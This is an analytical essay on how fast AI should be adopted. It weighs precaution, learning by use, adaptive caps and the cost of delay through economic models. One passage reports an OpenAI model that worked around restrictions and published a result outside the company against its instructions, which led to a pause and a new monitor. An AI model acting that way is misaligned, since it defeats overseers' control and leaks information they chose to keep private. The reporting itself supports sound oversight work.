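The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn uncertainty into a rule for governments. Governments agreed to a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This only removes an excuse for inaction. A group of scientists, officials and activists issued a stronger form in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity.

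Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing. If a regulator forbids an AI system that finds tumours until its makers prove it safe, some patients may die of tumours it would have found. The principle would require the regulator to prove that the ban was safe too, which the regulator couldn't do. On Sunstein's account, the principle seems useful only because people consider just some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to think of nature as kind, and fear whatever risk comes most easily to mind. Sunstein later expanded this argument into a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005).

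*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect one such bias. People who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity should explain why its present level is best. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever exists. The paper applies the test to human intelligence, since many people who oppose raising it would not want to lower it either.

The test is awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who wants neither to slow AI down nor to speed it up has to explain why the current pace, which depends on how much investors will spend and how many chips factories can make, is about right. Someone who wants to hold AI at its present level has to say whether last year's level would have been better. The second person can reasonably answer that people can raise the level later but may be unable to lower it. That is a reason to pause and assess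 the situation, but not to stop permanently.

### When should the worst case decide?

Defenders of precaution have tried to say when people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice would guarantee them, and the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that people should consider only realistic outcomes, so that no one could win the argument just by imagining a worse disaster.

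The first condition plausibly holds for the long-run effects of AI, and the third holds if losing control of AI is a realistic outcome. The second is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might not mind waiting ten years for the benefits of AI, but someone with a disease that AI could help cure will mind very much. The conditions also assume that caution guarantees an acceptable outcome. If a disaster that only AI could prevent is realistic too, waiting doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, and Gardiner's principle no longer supports waiting.

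Steel (2015) answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Under Steel's consistency requirement, people must judge a precaution's possible harms by the same standard of evidence as the danger it addresses. If a plausible account of how AI could cause a catastrophe is enough to justify restricting it, then a plausible account of how the restriction could cause one is enough to rule the restriction out. If the standard is so low that it rules out every option, people should raise it until it permits at least one. Among the permitted precautions, they should choose the one that achieves its aim with the least harm or expense.

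This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it makes the principle much less of a shortcut. Supporters of slowing AI now have to compare the evidence that AI is dangerous with the evidence that slowing it is dangerous, rather than just point out that the danger of AI is uncertain.

### Keeping options open

A simpler reply to the symmetry objection needs no probabilities. Adopting the technology with freedom to stop yields 20 if it is harmless and −30 if it is harmful. Adopting it irreversibly yields 20 or −60. Reversible adoption is equally good if the technology is harmless and better if it is harmful, so people should prefer it whatever they think the chances are. The same would hold if the surprise were a good one, because a society that can change course can also expand its use of the technology.

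The reply is strongest when reversibility has no drawbacks, which is rare. Firms may invest less in AI services that a government can switch off, and a government could misuse that power. People then have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, which complicates the argument. But when the drawbacks are small, as when a company keeps a tested older model ready in case a new one fails, neither ignorance of the odds nor the symmetry objection is much of a reason to forgo reversibility.

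No such argument exists for slowness itself. Waiting yields 10 if the technology is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, while reversible adoption yields 20 and −30 respectively. People without probabilities could sensibly choose either. The case for slowness is stronger when adoption has to be slow to stay reversible, for instance because serious harm could otherwise happen before anyone noticed the warning signs.

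### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that nobody can give meaningful probabilities for AI catastrophe, but they think this counts against drastic restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, while forecasters of AI risk have neither and often give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

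They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Many of the measures they propose would help however AI develops. Governments could hire more technical experts, set up early warning systems, require companies to report harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting the number of people and companies that can obtain powerful AI. A society that relied on this might have no other defence if someone stole a model's weights.

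Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), compares AI with the early internet. Worms that spread between computers did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and improve how companies issued fixes, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want a stronger justification when less restrictive measures could deal with the same risk. They estimate that restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most before others caught up. They also admit that governments have done little about resilience so far, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

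A few months could still help a hospital that has not yet repaired its software. They partly acknowledge this when they say that restricting access might help in the short run. Resilience takes time to build, so it is often a reason to pace AI as well as an alternative to doing so.

Resilience also requires that people can still recover after the shock, which they couldn't do if they had permanently lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that danger as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect organisations to let AI systems make important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of their assumptions, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads fast, organisations will have less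 time to test systems on less important decisions first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support for more competition in AI, including through the open release of models, fits badly with their other proposals. They accept that such competition could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Giving hospitals, software companies and other defenders early access to a hosted model would achieve part of the same aim, and the company hosting it could still switch it off.

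## Are harms discovered by waiting or by using?

In the worked example, waiting one period was worth 8 if time revealed whether the technology was harmful, and only 2 if it did not, so most of the case for waiting depends on how people learn about harms. Drug companies find many side effects in trials before a drug goes on sale, and longer trials usually find more. But nobody could have discovered in a laboratory what cars would do to towns. Premise 3 is that time brings knowledge or protection. Waiting does bring knowledge if AI is like a new drug, but if it is more like the car, a society that holds back may meet the same surprises later.

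### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If so, a "disaster" strikes at a random date, and every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others can't. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

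Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. But if one were coming, it might well have struck already, so each quiet year is mildly good news. Let μ be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. By Bayes' rule, the estimate changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year. After 20 quiet years it is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

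A sector should switch when its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the current chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector could not switch back and by the value of everything it would lose from then on. As people grow more confident and the new technology's advantage increases, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best path is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

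Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4% a year and an old technology that improves by 2% a year. The new technology starts out as good as the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms too. Their formula gives roughly these dates.

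| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology reaches its first sector earlier but takes longer to reach every sector, even though it is the better technology if no disaster comes. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times its first-year amount if the loss grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. This second reason may not persuade people who will not live to see those benefits.

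The result holds only when the damage would be larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Better ways of preventing misuse could also justify faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman expect firms left to themselves to adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation even if the result was a disaster for democracy. A uniform tax would delay every firm's adoption without changing the order, but a rule barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting AI until a set date could change it.

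All these dates depend on the assumption that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But in their example, people become steadily more confident that the technology is safe during the first 9 or 18 years, when no sector uses it. The absence of harm in those years is poor evidence of safety, unless researchers have been looking for the harm or people in another country have been using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

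### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In Gans's model, a society chooses how much of a technology to adopt in the first of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share adopted, so a society that adopts none of it has no chance of finding out by then.

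Gans thinks lab learning works well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI may discourage students by making schoolwork harder to assess, but it may also give them a personal tutor. A short trial would probably detect the discouragement but miss some of the benefit, because teachers and students take time to adapt. A trial can also miss harms. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but have wider effects once everyone's friends are using it.

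If people can reverse adoption, learning by doing is always a reason to adopt more. It can justify adopting a technology that is expected to do more harm than good in the first period. In the worked example, adoption causes a net loss on average once the chance of harm exceeds 25%. But if full use reveals whether the technology is harmful and the society can then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. The society accepts an expected loss now for the chance to discover that the technology is safe and keep using it.

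When adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning through use depends on what people would have done without it. Someone who would have adopted the technology fully should hold back somewhat, because the harm might be discovered before everyone is stuck. Someone who would have refused it may have a reason to adopt some of it, since refusing means never finding out. In the worked example, refusal gives way to partial adoption when the chance of harm is between 25% and about 29%. The range is narrow because the society has to live permanently with whatever it adopts in order to learn.

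Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a pause, although one that taught people nothing might still give them time to build defences.

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, called for more small experiments, rather than pausing or rushing ahead everywhere, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose something similar for new algorithms. A regulator would decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for testing. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it.

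### How large should a trial be?

Whether small experiments are enough depends on how much they reveal. Suppose that adoption in the worked example is irreversible, that the society tries the technology at a tenth of full scale, and that any amount of use reveals the truth.

The trial yields 0.2 on average in the first period, a tenth of what full adoption would yield. With probability 0.8, the technology then proves harmless, and the society adopts it fully and gains 10. With probability 0.2, it proves harmful, and the society loses 3 because it cannot undo the tenth it has adopted. The expected total is 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6. This is nearly as good as waiting if harms become known with time alone, and much better than waiting if they become known only through use.

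Now suppose, as Gans does, that the chance of detecting harm equals the share adopted, x. The average yield in the first period is 2x. In the second period, a harmless technology again contributes 8. If the technology is harmful, there is a chance x that the society has found out, and it then loses 30x on the part it cannot give up. There is a chance 1 − x that it has not found out, and it then adopts fully and loses 30. The total is

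2x + 8 − 0.2 × [30x² + 30(1 − x)] = 2 + 8x − 6x².

Gans's general version has a benefit b, damage d, a probability of harm μ, and a weight δ on the second period. The society maximises

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The values in the worked example are b = 10, d = 40, μ = 0.2 and δ = 1. Damage is 40 because a harmful technology still brings its benefit of 10, for a net loss of 30. Whenever the answer lies between 0 and 1 and the technology is worth adopting on average, the best share is

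x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

which here is two-thirds. The formula printed in Gans (2024), a January draft of the paper with the same title, gives five-sixths instead. But adopting five-sixths is worth only 4.5 by the draft's own objective, compared with about 4.7 for two-thirds.

The table compares the choices when nobody can undo adoption.

| What reveals the harm | Wait | Adopt 10% | Adopt two-thirds | Adopt fully |
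|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 8 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Any use, however small | 2 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Use, in proportion to its scale | 2 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4 |

Someone who does not know which row describes AI has a good reason to prefer the 10% trial. It does very well in the top two rows and is still better than waiting in the bottom row. But in the bottom row it does much worse than two-thirds adoption, which few people would call a trial.

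If the society could reverse adoption, the bottom row would follow the formula 2 + 8x, and full adoption would be best, at 10. The term −6x² is the loss from irreversibility. In Gans's model, making AI easier to withdraw is therefore a reason to use more of it sooner. This is slightly awkward for people who want AI to be both slow and reversible, because making it more reversible weakens their argument for slowness.

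But the freedom to stop is valuable only if people notice the harm. If even full use had only a 50% chance of revealing it, reversible adoption would be worth 7 instead of 10, because the society would fail to notice a harmful technology half the time and keep using it.

A firm's own uncertainty can also be a reason to run a trial. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, greater uncertainty about how good AI will become makes both piloting and waiting more valuable, but usually doesn't change the value of deploying immediately.

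### A speed limit that adapts

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, news about a technology comes both from use and from the passage of time, and the two can interact. For instance, a side effect might show up only after many people had used the technology for several years, so neither a long wait without users nor a brief period with many users would reveal it.

Their question is how a regulator should control the firm in this model, which can never scale the technology back down. They also assume the following:

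- The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is good.
- The firm gains more than its share if things go well, or bears less than its share of the harm if they go badly.
- The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, who does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants.
- The regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce a limit on it.

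In each period, the regulator works out what scale society should choose, given what it knows, and sets that as the cap. The firm may operate at any scale up to the cap without penalty. The regulator can raise the cap quickly after reassuring news and leave it unchanged after bad news.

Their first theorem is that no other policy guarantees a better worst case than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. The worst case is a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator's best option is then to choose the path directly, and the cap achieves the same result. A firm that knows more may decide to stay below the cap. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down is bad enough that society also benefits from the slower pace.

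The other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A regulator might announce a strict tax and later find that it no longer serves any purpose. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a plainly better one. Both results still hold if people can also make a bad technology safe over time, even if this is harder at larger scales.

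In the worked example, a firm collects all the benefits of the technology but bears only half the harm, and wider use makes harm more likely to be detected. The firm adopts the technology fully at once, which is worth 4 to society. Capping adoption at two-thirds in the first period raises this to about 4.7. In the second period, the regulator keeps the cap if harm has come to light and lifts it if not.

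This is a strong argument for the form of the policy, but it doesn't show that the limit should be low. If people learn mostly by using the technology, the right limit may be so high that it hardly slows anyone. The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the firm, but not if it knows little about AI itself. To set the limit, the regulator needs a probability that the technology is bad, which nobody can supply under deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to settle where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Their model has a single firm, so it doesn't deal with rivals.

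### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a much broader case for learning by using in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (learning from harm and recovering). He criticised governments for wanting "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it will do no harm. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) reviews the book at length.

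The argument has three parts. First, nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. Second, the same things bring both safety and danger, so banning a technology to avoid its dangers also means losing whatever protection it would have brought. Third, a society as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and some fail. If governments protected every firm, town and profession from failure, the society would not learn how to deal with new dangers.

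Wildavsky supported anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which help with dangers that nobody foresaw. On this view, deep uncertainty about AI is a reason to keep building and using it, whereas supporters of slower development draw the opposite conclusion.

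In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted the idea that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

Short agrees that people have to take some risks to become safer, but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Life has become safer partly because scientists looked for hazards and governments acted on what they found, which is a form of anticipation. The people who suffer from an error may not be the ones who benefit from the trial. Short also thinks Wildavsky relies too heavily on experience and neglects theory, which might let people predict more. With AI, developing theory would mean working out why models behave as they do, as well as recording what they do.

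Trial and error also protects a whole system only if its parts fail separately. When one restaurant poisons its customers, the others stay open and learn from it. But if a million firms rely on the same AI model, a fault in it can affect them all on the same day. Short makes a similar point about tightly coupled systems, drawing on Perrow.

Wildavsky's advice was to "sample the unknown in small doses", which supports gradual adoption at least as well as it supports speed. He disagreed with supporters of pacing mostly about who should decide the size of the dose, since he preferred markets to regulators.

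### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has a policy of learning by using, which it calls iterative deployment. An early statement of it, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), said the company wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience running them in the real world, because a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. It called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

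OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the policy depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If it is, each system resembles the one before, so people can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. If progress comes in sudden jumps, people can learn much less about future systems from current ones, and can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it used to expect a jump and now expects continuous progress. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

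OpenAI gives GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of its earlier approach. It at first released only a smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, OpenAI's chief executive now considers those worries overblown but credits the episode with leading to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative. This seems right, since OpenAI released a little, watched what happened and then released more. The fact that the harm never came does not show that the caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm it guards against never happens.

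The newer statements keep the main idea. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated it in April, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) quotes the passage saying that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, is more guarded. It says that companies must combine pre-release tests with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and "the ability to pause or roll ...".

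OpenAI wrote this after problems with a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had passed through the company's existing tests, but in limited use by staff it sometimes looked for ways around restrictions that earlier models had worked within. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

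This is a good example of learning by using, because the tests had missed the problem and a few more months of the same tests would probably have missed it too. But OpenAI learned of the problem when a small group of its own staff used the model, and it could cut off their access at once. The case supports running a small, closely watched trial, and it doesn't show that the company had to release the model to the public to discover the problem.

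Even this trial had an irreversible effect. The model once published a research result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it. The method was harmless, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

Calling a release "iterative" can also hide how large a step it is. A new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but the company may give it to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. For a harm that depends on how many people use AI, such a release is much closer to full adoption than to a trial.

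### Where AI's problems have come to light

The cases so far give some idea of how much use it takes to discover a problem with AI.

| Problem | What brought it to light | Scale of use required |
|---|---|---|
| A long-running model working around restrictions | Monitored use inside OpenAI | Small |
| A way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Outside researchers trying to get past them | Small |
| Doctors finding fewer growths without AI | A comparison of results before and after AI | 19 doctors at four centres |
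| Users' attachment to GPT-4o | Complaints when OpenAI removed it | Large |
| Possible loss of jobs for young workers | National employment data, which economists still dispute | Very large |

A few dozen users and someone to watch them were enough to reveal the problems that concerned a model's own behaviour or its effect on the person using it. Even users' attachment to GPT-4o might have come to light sooner if OpenAI had first withdrawn the model from a small group. A small trial can't show the full effect on jobs, which depends on how many firms use AI and how they respond to one another. An experiment with ten firms could show whether each hired fewer young people, but not whether the young people they didn't hire found work elsewhere.

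This list is too short to prove much, and it is biased towards problems that appear quickly, because a harm that takes twenty years to show up could not be on it yet.

Small trials can be misleading when harms appear only at scale. Suppose that in the worked example no harm shows until half the society uses the technology. A 10% trial is then worth 2.2, hardly more than waiting, because people learn nothing from it. It may also do damage if they take the lack of visible harm as proof of safety. The best choice is to adopt exactly half, which is worth 6, but nobody would know beforehand that half was the right amount.

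Wide use doesn't guarantee that people will learn whether a technology is harmful either, as the dispute over AI's effect on young people's jobs shows. That dispute would be easier to settle if some regions or firms had adopted AI later than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring, because researchers could then compare early and late adopters. A staggered introduction might therefore teach people more than a uniform delay or a simultaneous launch.

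Learning by using also takes time. Even six months of data from the Polish centres left it unclear whether any loss of skill would last. If a hospital replaces its AI system every few months, researchers may never learn what any one version did. Gans's argument is a reason to start using a technology, perhaps widely, but in that model the technology stays the same. The argument gives no reason to move quickly from one level of capability to the next, and each new level may make earlier findings out of date.

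However, more capable AI models can help researchers learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI development to study when to schedule a single pause for safety research. It finds that pausing early is best unless stronger AI models would make the research more productive and earlier findings would lose their value before people needed them.

None of this helps with a harm that would be permanent the first time it happened. If people learned only through use that an AI system could escape their control for good, they would learn it too late to act. For such harms they have to rely on laboratory tests, theory, and milder failures in weaker systems, like the ones OpenAI's staff noticed, even though tests that models can recognise are a poor substitute for experience.

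## What does delay cost, and when does it add danger?

According to premise 5, the benefits of a slower pace outweigh the losses from delay. In the worked example, waiting meant losing only one period's benefits, and nothing bad happened in the meantime. With AI, people may die because of the delay, and waiting may itself be dangerous.

People who want advanced AI soon often hope it will cure disease. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants to slow AI down, but someone with the same hopes could easily conclude that every month of delay matters.

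### The surgery comparison

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, to playing Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make AI risk a serious subject, rejects this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during the operation, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the patient dies anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. On this view, everyone now alive will die if society never builds one.

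In the paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mainly how long and how well they would live. He leaves future generations and stranger questions, such as the moral status of digital minds, for later work. He also warns that the results do not by themselves support any policy.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

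### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the fuller model, safety research gradually reduces the risk of the launch, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. The best time to launch is

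t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waiting times.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

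Waits are short if research reduces the risk very quickly, or so slowly that waiting achieves little. In the middle column, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about as many lives as would be lost to ordinary deaths that year. A 19% risk is slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, so Bostrom and the critics disagree about what people stand to gain, not about the size of the risk.

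The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years only if people die at the same rate at every age. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the formula uses that figure and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is then about a decade instead of eight months.

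Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of those extra centuries. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens the wait. He also argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system and use its help. The best plan is therefore often to reach that capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would test the system during the pause, launching it earlier if it kept passing and later if it kept failing.

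Medical progress would make a longer wait more attractive. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. Existing AI might help bring this about, so a society could reduce the harm from delay by using its current models for medical research.

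### Future people and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds all this abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that for some inputs, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. People also care about things the model leaves out, including future generations. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom's paper doesn't mention.

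Accepting the objection about future people makes the best wait much longer in Bostrom's basic model. Suppose that each living person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%. If people value humanity's survival ten times as much, the best wait is 39 years, by which time the risk is below 1%. These figures assume that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

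Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. This doesn't answer Häggström, since extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and concern for them is not balanced by a matching concern that favors speed. Consent is a harder matter because people who are dying have not consented to a delay either, though the survivors of a delay could revisit the decision, while extinction would leave no one to do so.

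### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how great a risk of extinction those gains would justify.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones shows that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times yearly consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). This multiple rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

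How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, written γ. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption. This reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, after 40 years of using AI. The total risk of extinction is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
- If γ is 2, it is worth 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after 4.5 years, and the total risk is about 4%.

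If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever their value of γ.

Jones also considers a single gamble when people first adopt AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much extra consumption can benefit them. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because the gain and the loss are both measured in lives, and extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods.

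*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that when risk aversion is above 1, people should tolerate very little risk of extinction however fast the economy grows. The case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, at least for people with ordinary risk aversion. It also depends on medical advances that only the more dangerous AI could bring.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and accepts that many people would disagree. Jones's calculations also leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the calculations to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice in some cases.

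### State risk and step risk

Whether delay makes AI safer depends partly on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up the longer people stay at a given level of capability. For example, criminals have more time to misuse existing models. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave.

Suppose an advance normally takes 12 months, with a state risk of 0.5 percentage points a month and a step risk of 10 points. If H is the total of these risks, written as a fraction, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

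| How the advance happens | State risk | Step risk | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 months | 6 | 10 | 16 | 14.8% |
| Over 24 months, without new protection | 12 | 10 | 22 | 19.7% |
| Over 24 months, with research that halves both risks | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10.4% |

Stretching the advance over 24 months doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so delay alone makes people less safe. The slower path is safer only if protections developed in the extra time remove more than 27% of the total risk.

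Other technologies bring step risks too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts their combined step risk this century at about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. If a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from new biological weapons, for example, it might be safer to build it before anyone builds the weapons. But hurrying would also leave less time to make the superintelligence safe, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. The paper discusses an alternative that Bostrom calls differential technological development, in which people delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones rather than choosing one speed for everything.

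### Can faster growth make people safer?

Stopping technological development would also be unsafe if dangerous technologies already exist. Suppose nuclear weapons and engineered viruses together have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation. A society that stayed permanently at this level of technology, with the same yearly risk, would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

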